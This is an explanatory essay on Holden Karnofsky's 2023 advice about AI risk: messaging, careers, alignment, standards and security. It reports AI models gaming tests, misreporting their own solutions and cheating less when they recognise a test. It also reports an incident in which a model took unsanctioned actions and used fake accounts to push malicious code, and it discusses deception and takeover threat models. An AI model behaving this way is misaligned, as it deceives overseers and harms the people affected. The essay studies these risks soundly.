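# Holden Karnofsky's 2023 advice on helping with "the most important century"

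## The argument behind the advice

In early 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published four posts on his blog, Cold Takes, with practical advice on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* came out on 25 January and is for anyone with an audience, however small. *Jobs that can help with the most important century* followed on 10 February, *What AI companies can do today to help* on 20 February and *How major governments can help with the most important century* on 24 February. Karnofsky had argued in a series of posts in 2021 that AI could make the 21st century the most important in human history. The 2023 posts are his advice to people who accept that argument.

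The 2021 series had offered little advice of this kind. Its closing post, *Call to Vigilance*, appeared on 14 September 2021 in place of the usual call to action. Karnofsky explained that too many questions remained open about which actions would help and which would do harm. He asked readers to take the few clearly good actions available and otherwise to get into a better position to act later. They could learn about AI and policy, steer their careers towards relevant work, and meet other people with the same concerns. He recommended meeting them through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. He also linked to a form where readers could leave their details in case he or a grantee needed someone like them. By January 2023 he was calling his earlier ideas "pretty lame suggestions".

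### The 2021 thesis

The series focuses on a hypothetical kind of AI that Karnofsky named PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It is his version of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the largest economic shifts in history.

Karnofsky's own summary, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, uses economic history to argue that PASTA could transform the world. For most of the past, he argued, more food supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more food. His toy example starts with eight units of food and eight ideas, each of which multiplies the food supply by 1.5. That yields 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units, enough for 205 people with 205 ideas. This feedback loop broke a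 couple of hundred years ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. PASTA would restore it, because extra resources would pay for extra AIs, which would supply the ideas. In standard growth models, a technology that fully automates innovation sends productivity to infinity within this century. Karnofsky's argument requires much less than that. He thought AI might pack the equivalent of hundreds of years of progress into a few months.

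Karnofsky argued that the world after such an explosion would be "radically unfamiliar". His example was digital people, conscious beings made of software who could be copied and run at different speeds. A society of them might have no disease or poverty, or it might live under a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Either kind of society could spread through the galaxy and last for a very long time, and people alive today might influence which one comes about.

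In the jobs post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky repeated that PASTA was more likely than not this century, with a chance of more than 10% within about 15 years. In 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. One of the methods behind these estimates compared the computation in AI models with that in a human brain, and estimated when models as large as the brain or larger would become affordable to train. A survey of AI researchers gave similar results. Karnofsky acknowledged that there was no real field of AI forecasting, and that it was hard to be confident when so few people had discussed the question.

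Some members of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main public discussion site, rejected the premise. One critic complained that Karnofsky had never defined "important", so nobody could compare two centuries or prove him wrong. The same critic thought he had paid too little attention to the very low prior odds that this century is the most important. Karnofsky himself had put those odds below one in ten million, because civilisation might last for billions of years, but he had argued that the present century is plainly not an average one. A defender replied that Karnofsky was writing accessible blog posts, which should not be judged as philosophy papers. Philosophers have debated the question more precisely. William MacAskill argued that the present era is very unlikely to be unusually influential. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill's definition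 of influence was ambiguous and that neither of his two arguments cast much doubt on the idea that the present is unusually influential.

The complaint about definitions seems fair, but it barely weakens the 2023 advice. Someone choosing a job needs to know whether transformative AI may arrive within their working lifetime and whether it could go badly. How this century ranks among all the others doesn't affect that choice. The forecasts matter far more, and they are the part Karnofsky claimed to be least certain about.

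### Why he expected danger by default

Karnofsky traced the danger to the way developers train AI, which is by trial and error, rewarding the behaviour they like. He thought a powerful enough system trained this way would probably aim for particular states of the world, much as a chess program aims for checkmate. Those aims would differ from the intended ones because people make mistakes when they give rewards. If the human judges are wrong about some question, they reward the AI for the wrong answer and unintentionally train it to deceive them. A system that pursues aims its developers did not intend is usually called misaligned AI.

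Such systems would not have to be smarter than people to take control. Businesses would use them throughout the economy, with access to money and equipment and the ability to copy themselves, until they outnumbered humans. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview published that July, Karnofsky said that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that no AI ever surpasses the most capable human.

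Karnofsky gives four reasons, each with a nickname, why tests might fail to reveal the problem. A system that has stopped misbehaving may only have learned to hide it, like the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while he was doping. A system that behaves well under human control may act differently once it has a chance to take over, as King Lear's daughters did once he gave them his kingdom. Nobody can run a clean test of that situation in advance. Weak systems may be as poor a guide to strong ones as lab mice are to human patients. And if AI goes far beyond human ability, there is no precedent, so preparing for it is like preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

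Developers would have to act on this ambiguous evidence while racing one another for enormous profits. In December, Karnofsky (2022) had described their dilemma in *Racing through a minefield*. A developer that moves too fast could cause a catastrophe, but one that moves too slowly could let someone less cautious cause one. He thought problems would remain even if AI were well-behaved. If a few months' lead in AI amounts to a lead of centuries in technology, the leading country could dominate all the others, so it would matter a great deal which country led. He also worried that very wide access to AI might let almost anyone build a biological weapon.

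### Four things that could help

Most of Karnofsky's recommendations to workers, companies and governments support four measures: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and strong security.

Alignment researchers try to build AI that has no unintended aims and can still compete with the best systems available. Karnofsky saw three main hopes. Researchers might learn to read a system's aims directly from its internal workings, which he called "digital neuroscience". They might limit what a system knows or how far ahead it plans. Or they might set AI systems to check and criticise one another. None of these has to work for ever, because a method that holds for long enough would let developers use early, safe systems to do huge amounts of further alignment research. He told Wiblin that this idea could work, but that in some ways he hated it because it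 puts the problem off until the world is changing at a frantic pace.

Standards are tests and safety conditions that every potentially dangerous AI project must meet, and monitoring checks that it does. Karnofsky imagined that the leading companies would begin by voluntarily promising not to build or deploy a system unless they could convincingly show it was safe. Employees and investors would put some pressure on newer companies to make the same promise. Governments could later write the rules into laws and treaties and look for projects that evade them, as the United States already looks for signs of secret nuclear programmes. Besides delay, Karnofsky wanted the rules to make safety research profitable, because a company would have to pass a safety test before it could sell a product. He told Wiblin that drug companies are good at clinical trials because their regulator demands them.

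A successful, careful AI project is a developer that stays among the leaders and also gives priority to reducing risk. It could design tests for danger, warn the world about what it found in its own models, make deals with competitors, lobby for standards and use its best AI for safety work. Karnofsky admitted that success and caution might conflict, because a company needs money and speed to stay among the leaders, and most of what he wanted from a careful company provides neither. He also warned that a company that gets the balance wrong leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

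Security is on the list because AI models can be stolen. Training produces a set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Protecting them against a determined government would take measures well beyond normal commercial practice.

Theft also shows how much the four measures depend on one another. A careful developer with a year's lead might plan to spend it on alignment research. If a reckless competitor steals the model's weights, the lead is gone, and the careful developer has in effect built the dangerous system for the thief, who has no reason to respect anybody's standards. Standards depend on alignment research, since a rule requiring evidence of safety is of little use until someone knows how to produce it. They also help the careful company, because its rivals would have to meet them too. Alignment researchers may need the most advanced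 models, which only the leading companies have. In mid-2023 Karnofsky thought standards were the least developed of the four measures, with little work yet under way.

### Caution and competition

People who accept the whole argument so far can still want opposite things. Karnofsky explained why in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post in his 2021 Cold Takes series, where he distinguished two frames. In the caution frame, the main danger is a race to build powerful AI that leaves everyone worse off. The worst outcome is a world run by misaligned AI, followed by one where rival coalitions with advanced technology rush to outgrow or fight each other. In the competition frame, what matters most is which countries, companies or people build powerful AI first, because they will make the crucial decisions afterwards.

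People in the caution frame will want to discourage investment in AI and build trust between the major powers, perhaps through meetings like the Pugwash conferences, which aim to reduce the risk of war. People in the competition frame will want more AI investment in the less authoritarian countries and faster progress at the companies with the wisest leaders, and will often favour a more adversarial foreign policy. Each group may regard the other's work as harmful.

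Much of the disagreement comes down to how hard alignment is. If it is easy, whoever builds powerful AI first will probably get the AI they wanted, so it matters a great deal who that is. If it is very hard, everyone loses, including whoever builds it first. Karnofsky pointed to an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically damage the future below 5% and others put it above 95%. He gave serious weight to both frames. He also noted that they can overlap, since a cautious person might want one country to hurry now and gain a big enough lead to slow down later.

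Even so, he expected competition to attract more support than it deserved. He thought people find it more stirring to help the good side beat the bad side than to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone, and that they are too sure which side is good. Speeding up a favoured company or country is also lucrative and exciting. And people fear falling behind a hostile power more readily than they fear misaligned AI, which reminds them of *The Terminator*. These guesses about psychology are plausible, but he gave no data for them in 2021.

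His own list also contains this tension. Supporting a successful, careful AI project involves judging which company ought to be ahead. That question comes from the competition frame, and Karnofsky had a personal interest in the answer.

### Karnofsky's position in early 2023

Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for evidence-backed charities, and then Open Philanthropy. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile page *Holden Karnofsky*, Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. It had given grants to several of the organisations he mentioned in the jobs post, and he sat on the boards of two of them, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was co-founder and president of the AI company Anthropic. She had previously worked at its competitor OpenAI and owned shares in both. He disclosed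 all this in footnotes.

On 23 February, the day before the governments post, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would spend at least three months or so from 8 March working directly on AI safety, starting with standards. A commenter asked how he would handle his conflict of interest, and warned that AI companies could design self-regulation mainly to look helpful and keep governments away. Karnofsky replied in March that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and none of her OpenAI shares. He promised to be open about the conflict and said he might only advise on standards, or not work on them at all. He later joined Anthropic, where he works on its responsible scaling policy, a published document that sets out which safeguards different AI capabilities would require.

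The conflict of interest bears on some of the advice more than the rest. Karnofsky hoped for a careful company at the front of the field, wanted self-regulation to come first, and advised governments not to commit to specific regulations yet. A shareholder in an AI company might like all three for financial reasons. But he also gave advice that a shareholder would probably not want to hear. He told AI companies on Cold Takes that the fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers they put out, the better, and that the world would probably be better off if transformative AI took longer to arrive.

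## What to tell other people about AI risk

The first of Karnofsky's four Cold Takes posts, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, is the one with advice for nearly everybody. Few people can do alignment research or run an AI company, but almost anyone can talk to friends or write something online. Karnofsky guessed that this could matter a lot. Very few people understood the main ideas about AI risk, and many found the subject too weird to bring up, so hearing others discuss it sensibly might make it feel more normal. He also meant the post for journalists, novelists, TikTokers and other people with an audience, but he spent much of it on how their efforts could backfire.

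### The friend who joins the race

Karnofsky told a story about someone who wants a friend to care about AI risk. The person argues that AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes, and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without first believing in the power, so the conversation starts with the power, but that is also the easier part to understand. The friend accepts it, never fully grasps the danger, and sets out to make sure that the right people or the right country build powerful AI first, adopting the competition frame rather than the caution frame.

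Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, which he felt he shouldn't describe. He worried most about people in and around governments, especially in national security, whom he saw as obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers that threaten the whole world, such as pandemics. He didn't think publicity about AI risk had done more harm than good, though he acknowledged that one could argue this by blaming it for attracting investment to AI. Without the publicity, he thought, there would be almost no awareness of the risks and no community working on them. He thought the world would be worse off that way, even if it might have more time before dangerous AI arrived.

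The story explains why he didn't want people to spread either of two messages by itself. One is that AI is hugely important and may arrive soon, which is all the friend took in. The other is that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how, or with a focus on the risks that are easiest to understand. Calling a technology dangerous implies that it is powerful, so this message can start the same rush. It also leaves people with a poor idea of what the danger is. When an early problem goes away, they may decide the worry was exaggerated and support developing AI as fast as possible.

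By July 2023, when Wiblin and Harris published their interview with him, Karnofsky thought that one more person hyping AI would make much less difference than before. He still advised against stressing AI's power without also conveying how it could endanger everyone at once, since plenty of people had not yet joined the rush into AI. But with the many audiences who already knew that AI was a big deal, he thought communicators could go straight to the details of the threat.

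### The six messages

Karnofsky recommended six messages, starting with the idea that misaligned AI could come into conflict with all humans, including the people who built it. Anyone who believes this has a reason to slow down and cooperate, because building such an AI first offers no protection. Films such as *The Matrix* have made the idea familiar, but people tend to dismiss it as science fiction. He therefore wanted communicators to explain how training could produce a system with dangerous aims, because he feared the concern would otherwise sound like "lazy anthropomorphism".

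Karnofsky gave Wiblin and Harris two short ways to explain AI risk. The first is that humans are the only beings that can develop their own science and technology, and if AI becomes able to do so too, nobody should be too confident that humans will stay in control. The second is that humans emerged from a process of trial and error, much like AI training, with an agenda that turned out badly for other species.

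Another message is that AI could behave deceptively, so evidence of its safety might be misleading. A related one is that AI projects should have to demonstrate that a powerful system is safe before they deploy it. Karnofsky thought public pressure on companies to meet safety standards could matter a lot later. He also wanted more people to believe that companies and other institutions may need to act in unusual ways, for example by putting humanity ahead of shareholders. He wrote that it made him sweat when people at AI companies seemed to treat commercial success and benefiting humanity as roughly the same goal.

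Karnofsky's message about alignment research was that it is good for society. Most of his readers couldn't do the research, but they could help give it prestige. He had mixed feelings about the prestige of science in general, because he thought science had been good for humanity so far but that more powerful technology brought a growing risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the gains. He wanted people to distinguish especially dangerous science from especially beneficial science, and he put alignment research firmly in the beneficial group. Ideally, people promoting the research would explain how particular approaches might work or fail, and what makes them intellectually interesting.

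Finally, he wanted people to hear that the world isn't ready. If there was no general slowdown, he hoped the mood would at least change. He wrote that excitement is the right response to a possible billion-dollar company, but that a possible most important century should make people feel a little sick and want to sit down and think. He suggested, without much confidence, that realistic descriptions of a world transformed by AI might have that effect. This is an odd suggestion from someone so worried about hype, because such descriptions might excite people just as easily.

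### Why reassuring tests could mislead

Karnofsky considered it crucial that people understand the message about deception. He was very worried about the following sequence of events:

1. AI systems become more powerful, some alarming incidents occur, and many people start to worry about AI risk.
2. Developers train the systems better, for instance by reinforcing the behaviour they want, and the incidents become less common.
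3. Concern fades, and people widely believe that someone has solved AI safety.
4. In fact, the training has made the systems deceptive. They behave well in most situations and cause trouble only when nobody would notice or when they could overpower humans entirely.

The sequence is troubling because its first three steps would look the same if the training had worked. Karnofsky thought that, with so much pressure to rush ahead, the outcome could depend on whether enough people asked what the encouraging experiments might have missed.

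Karnofsky borrowed an analogy from the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews or work trials that the child designs. Some applicants really want to help, some only want to please the child in the short run, and some want to take the money, but all of them can work out what a child would like to see. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he compared safety tests to a government that polls everyone about whether they are plotting a coup and is relieved when 0% say yes. Such a poll fails because the people answering it think about what the pollster wants to learn. He added that developers might remove enough risk to sell a product long before they had removed enough for AI to be used safely throughout the economy.

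In January 2023, Karnofsky conceded on Cold Takes that AI systems at the time "don't really do things like this". In a footnote, he mentioned some papers that claimed to have found similar behaviour, but he considered that behaviour pretty far from what worried him most.

### Models that recognise tests

That concession is now out of date, at least for tests. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) described cases in which a model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level in a few months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning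 that the scenario was probably fictional. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reported that the finding came from Neo Research, which also studied the model Kimi K2.6.

Anthropic released its newest model in November 2026 in two versions, Claude Mythos 5.2 and the more heavily safeguarded Claude Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) covered the release for Help Net Security in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running a model, and fewer attempts to break out of it are good news only if the model behaves equally well when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

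Anthropic's own figures don't settle that. The user cheema discussed them in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a site where many people debate AI risk. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal states to examine transcripts from its behavioural audits, and a judge had scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more is supposed to mean that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found the reporting confusing and complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

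Another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), tried to measure such an effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a honeypot, a test environment that tempts a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

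Before this, Fable 5.2 had cheated about 10% of the time across a larger set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. The rate was so low that peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, and some of the apparent cheating looked like a grading fault. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also cheated on a programming task that was not a honeypot but had exploitable flaws in its scoring. This is a small example of the third step in Karnofsky's sequence, in which a tester sees good results and begins to believe that the problem has gone away. The work took only a couple of days, the comparison covers one environment and one added line, and the post calls the results very tentative.

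Results from OpenAI researchers fit Karnofsky's fear less well. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, focusing on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas a model that behaved well only for its testers would do better in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. So merely knowing about a test didn't make these models behave better, but a model that correctly guesses a test's purpose might still get a flattering score.

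Alarming incidents, the first step in the sequence, have occurred. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) described how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. Karnofsky worried that people would not be able to tell these explanations apart.

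Anthropic is still concerned, however. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had also acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. None of this evidence shows a model waiting until it can overpower people. But a low rate of cheating on a benchmark is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere if one sentence about the benchmark can cut cheating by four fifths.

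### Depth before reach

Karnofsky wanted communicators to help people understand AI risk well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, not just agree that AI safety is important or click "like". He expected friends and regular readers to learn more than strangers who see a viral post, because they hear from the same person repeatedly. But he welcomed attempts by anyone skilled enough to make subtle ideas go viral.

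He also recommended concrete examples and analogies, though he told Wiblin and Harris that he was mediocre at metaphors himself. Wiblin offered him Katja Grace's comparison of AI developers to people standing on a frozen lake, where the ice is so thin that if anyone starts running, everyone falls through. A message this short can make the case for caution and discourage racing.

In a footnote on Cold Takes, Karnofsky defended his own 2021 series, which might seem to break his rules because its central claim was that AI could be enormously important, and soon. He argued that people needed to grasp that claim before they could do useful work, and said he had wanted to make it more credible and to find out where he was wrong. He had also taken precautions. He chose a title about a century because he expected a time frame that long to be less exciting to the people he worried about most. He brought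 up misaligned AI before discussing how soon transformative AI might arrive, warned at length against overrating competition, and ended with a post against rushing into action. He accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out. He said he wasn't sure he had got all the trade-offs right, and he didn't report whether the precautions had worked.

### The response on the EA Forum

The EA Forum version of the Cold Takes post had 129 karma, or points from readers' votes, in a stored copy. Lizka, who had the final say on which posts the Forum featured, curated it and praised its lists of risky and helpful messages, but questioned its warning about hyper-simplified ones. Lizka argued that simplifying can mean dumbing an idea down indiscriminately, or shortening it, picking out the key points and making technical arguments accessible. The second kind seemed badly needed to Lizka, because anyone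 can watch an impressive demonstration of a new AI system, while many of the arguments for danger are buried in technical texts.

A user called freedomandutility proposed a message with only three parts: AI could be very powerful, building it too quickly could be dangerous, and so people should fund a lot of safety research first. The user thought any more detail would do more harm than good by slowing the message down.

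Henry Howard didn't think the post belonged on the Forum's front page. He found it too self-assured and could identify only two messages in it: a comparison with Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, and the idea that AI which looks safe might not be. He also complained that it relied on five or ten other posts, many of which relied on still more. He wrote that either the ideas were that complex, or Karnofsky was explaining them badly, or the amount of reading made bad ideas hard to criticize. He thought the Forum's focus on AI was disproportionate and that featuring the post would add to it.

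The user sqgroves replied that the charge of self-assurance was too broad, since it would apply equally to anyone who recommends a list of charities. They counted five clear messages in the post, thought the ideas probably were complex, and attributed the complaint about the Forum's focus to a disagreement over how much AI safety matters. Karnofsky answered in March, agreeing that the post needed a lot of background but pointing out that many of its links had expandable boxes summarizing them.

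Howard had a point about the prerequisites. Karnofsky asked people to pass on difficult ideas in detail, which requires understanding them first, but a busy novelist or TikToker is unlikely to read ten essays before starting. His expandable boxes help readers follow the post, but probably don't prepare them well enough for the detailed discussion he wanted.

NunoSempere objected to featuring the post on different grounds, arguing that because Karnofsky didn't answer comments, discussing his work on a public forum was less valuable. Karnofsky largely agreed. He said he preferred to answer comments in bulk and had put it off for too long, and he told the Forum's curators to take his sparse participation into account.

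Ardenlk liked the idea of explaining how AI might develop dangerous aims, but warned against presenting one mechanism as the whole case. People might think the problem was solved once someone fixed that mechanism, or dismiss all the risks if the description turned out to be wrong. Karnofsky agreed. The warning usefully corrects his advice, because someone who followed the advice too literally could create the false confidence he feared.

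### Does talk of powerful AI encourage racing?

Much of the advice depends on the story of the friend being realistic. In 2023 Karnofsky still supported the story only with cases that he wouldn't describe, and neither he nor anyone who commented on the Forum copy of the Cold Takes post cited a survey or an experiment. One commenter, PeterSlattery, said that everyone on LinkedIn was already seeing posts about ChatGPT, so he no longer thought it likely that a post about AI safety would be what alerted someone to AI's potential and led them to speed up its development. He suspected that most people in his network had never seen a message about the more serious risks.

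Researchers could test the story directly by randomly assigning people to read one of four texts: that AI will soon be powerful, that it is dangerous in some unspecified way, freedomandutility's three-part message, or a full explanation of how misaligned AI could harm its own builders. They could then ask people whether their country should speed up AI development or slow it down, and ask again some weeks later. If the three-part message discouraged racing as well as the full explanation did, Karnofsky's insistence on depth would lose communicators a large audience for little benefit. If it made people more eager to race, he would be right to prefer a small audience that understands the argument.

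## Which jobs to take

Karnofsky thought most people could do far more good through their work than by talking to friends. In his jobs post on Cold Takes, he ranked a full-time job, or the money it pays, above all other ways of helping, because he thought people were generally much better at their jobs than at anything else they did. He listed eight kinds of work, mostly in the United States and Britain, and expected the list to change a lot from year to year.

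| Work | Who it suits |
|---|---|
| Safety research and engineering | People with technical ability, even without an AI background |
| Information security | Security experts, or people willing to start in a junior job, probably outside AI |
| Other jobs at AI companies | Generalists, though the pros and cons are both large |
| Government and the think tanks that advise it | Generalists who can wait a long time to have an effect |
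| Politics | Generalists with a clear view of which politicians to help |
| Forecasting | People with a strong record of predictions, who can do it part-time |
| Helping others into the field | Mostly generalists |
| Projects with little guidance | People who read the description and recognise themselves |

Most of these jobs require more than following instructions. Karnofsky warned that whatever someone does, somebody else will consider it useless or harmful, partly because people disagree about whether to prioritise caution or competition. He therefore advised readers to form their own views on the risks, or at least to work for an organisation whose leaders they trust.

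### Research, and finding out how bad the danger is

Safety research takes a lot of talent, but Karnofsky didn't think it required years of experience or a particular degree. He had seen physicists and others switch fields and succeed very quickly, and he expected the need for engineers to grow. He also told newcomers that most alignment researchers consider much of one another's work useless at best. He suggested spending a day every few months thinking about how one's research could help and how it could fail. The projects that excited him most tackled the problem of AI that only appears to behave well. He was sceptical of any that look good only if one assumes that problem away.

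Karnofsky wanted to distinguish threat assessment, which means finding out how dangerous AI systems could become, from work on making them safer. At the time, people tended to count both as alignment research. He compared threat assessment to medical research in which scientists give mice cancer to see whether they can cure it. AI researchers could deliberately build a system that deceives and manipulates people, then study which kinds of training produce deception and whether existing safety techniques remove it. A convincing demonstration might win support for standards. The research might also show that the threat is low, though he thought this would be harder to establish because new risks could appear as systems improve.

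Building deceptive AI on purpose is obviously risky. Karnofsky responded in a footnote that it may be better to have AI systems try to deceive people before they can reliably succeed, and that the worst outcome would be to get the same behaviour by accident in a very powerful system. Researchers now call such systems model organisms, and work with them has shown that much of alignment can be studied by experiment. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky explained that people can train a model to scheme, try a remedy and see whether it works.

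He also listed separately research into preventing misuse, such as training AI so that nobody can get its help with a biological weapon. He expected companies to do the easy part for commercial reasons, but not necessarily the intense work needed to stop very rare, catastrophic cases.

### The case for security

Information security is where Karnofsky departed most clearly from the usual advice. Effective altruists had concentrated on alignment, but he found it plausible that one more good person would help just as much in security. Security is also easier to learn, because a large profession outside AI can train newcomers. But he didn't think AI companies could solve their security problems just by hiring from that profession. A model is software, so it is much harder to guard than uranium, and people needed to start experimenting with defences many years before AI became extremely powerful.

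Security specialists were already hard to hire. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that when Open Philanthropy was looking for one, he asked a professional to keep an eye out for candidates. The professional laughed at him and said that everyone asked that, and that all the good people already had exciting, well-paid jobs. Karnofsky regretted that he and his colleagues hadn't promoted security more loudly, and thought it would probably have been better to emphasize security and alignment equally.

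Suppose an engineer has spent six years protecting payment systems at a bank and knows nothing about AI. Following Karnofsky's advice, she would start by reading about the risks, trying the leading models and asking people who do security at AI companies about their daily work, rather than by getting a degree in machine learning. She already knows how to protect a system without stopping her colleagues from working, a skill AI companies have trouble hiring for. She could apply to an AI company whose leaders she trusts, or research new security techniques. If nothing fits, she can stay at the bank, save money and watch for openings. A recent graduate with the same interest would first take a junior security job, probably outside AI, to learn from experienced people.

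By 2025 Karnofsky might have pointed her towards preventing sabotage instead of theft. He told 80,000 Hours that he was thinking of shifting his emphasis this way, because securing only some companies helps more against sabotage. If three of ten companies with similar models make theft impossible, a government that wants a model will steal one from the other seven, so the world gains little. But if an attacker sabotages those seven companies, or plants a hidden loyalty in their models, the three trustworthy models are worth a great deal, especially if their makers can prove the difference to customers.

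### Government, forecasting and unmapped work

People who want to advise governments could begin with other technology issues, since Karnofsky expected governments' interest in AI to grow. He especially valued expertise on countries that outsiders find hard to understand and that might build major AI projects, because it bears on whether to move cautiously, race ahead or seek common standards. He also listed campaign work and polling as ways to help get "sane and reasonable" people into power, but left readers to decide who those people were. In July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that slightly too many people were working on policy, especially American federal policy, because many had treated it as the default for anyone not doing alignment research.

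Forecasters could help by estimating when AI will be able to defeat humanity, or whether a line of safety research will succeed. Karnofsky acknowledged that such questions seem very hard to answer with the methods that prediction sites like Metaculus use.

Karnofsky thought some projects could have a huge impact, though people who took them on would have hardly any mentors. The main one was writing safety standards. He proposed starting by asking why anyone believed that existing AI systems weren't dangerous. A good answer would name the specific things the systems couldn't do and explain how people would notice when that changed. He also wanted an organisation to vet outside safety researchers so that AI companies could let them study their best models without secrets leaking. Another organisation could train potential board members for AI companies, because he knew of few people who were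 both prominent enough for the role and well informed about the risks.

### Staying put, and not sprinting

For readers who weren't ready to change careers, Karnofsky recommended learning about AI, talking about the risks and staying able to switch later. Being able to switch takes savings, and a social life and state of mind that can withstand the change. In early 2023, he saw few obvious places to donate. One option was to set money aside, perhaps in investments that would grow if AI became much more capable, and give it away when better opportunities appeared.

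Karnofsky later gave Wiblin and Harris an example of why waiting can be the better choice. A thriving accountant keeps learning and is ready to move into AI when a suitable job comes up, while someone with similar abilities forces himself into alignment research and barely keeps his job. Karnofsky expected the accountant to do more good. He regretted that nobody can boast about such readiness at an effective altruism meetup.

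On Cold Takes he also answered sceptics who ask why anyone who believes in the most important century still has hobbies or children. His advice was to "jog, don't sprint": find a suitable job and work about as hard as one would at any other. The benefit depends mostly on choosing the right job, being good at it and having good judgement, and he had seen people damage their judgement and mental health by going all in. This is sensible advice for work with so little feedback, since someone exhausted and completely committed to a plan will find it hard to admit the plan is wrong.

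### Jobs that help an AI company succeed

The jobs post attracted little discussion on the EA Forum. In a stored copy, the only question is about Karnofsky's remark that he would now write an old list of research questions somewhat differently. He replied that he had skimmed the list and might reframe some questions, but that the picture hadn't changed radically.

The post's most contentious advice concerns AI company jobs outside safety and security, such as sales or general engineering. In a footnote, Karnofsky linked to an argument by the AI researcher Katja Grace. By his summary, people in such jobs can do more harm than good by helping companies push ahead with dangerous AI before the world has paid much attention or prepared. He called this "a pretty reasonable take".

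His case for these jobs depends on the company. If it could become the successful, careful AI project he hoped for, helping it could be worth speeding up AI development somewhat. Employees also learn about AI, and valued ones can influence their leaders by speaking up, though he generally advised against taking a job mainly to gain that influence.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, examined the question more closely than anyone on the Forum thread. Open Philanthropy was its largest funder, so it was not an independent critic, but its host Rob Wiblin pressed Karnofsky in his and Harris's 2023 interview. Some people concerned about risk want DeepMind to lead, while others prefer OpenAI or Anthropic. If they all join their favourites, Wiblin said, AI may arrive sooner without the safest company gaining any advantage. Karnofsky replied that all three might be better than the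 alternatives. He added that if people's opinions of the companies are even loosely related to the truth, a split of 60%, 30% and 10% among them could still favour the best one.

That reply answers only half of the objection, because everyone who joins any of the three companies still helps to speed up the field, even if the best company gains on its rivals. Karnofsky declined to recommend a company, and said his conflict of interest meant that nobody should trust his recommendation anyway.

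### From few openings to 39 projects

In January 2024 Karnofsky wrote in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* that well-established organisations now had openings with fairly clear goals for people who knew little about AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute was hiring engineers and cybersecurity staff, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was also hiring engineers. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had jobs in alignment research and on their policies for dangerous capabilities. Several fellowships offered a way into policy work in Washington. Many of the jobs involved designing or running the tests that a system of standards would need, work he had listed a year earlier among the projects with little guidance.

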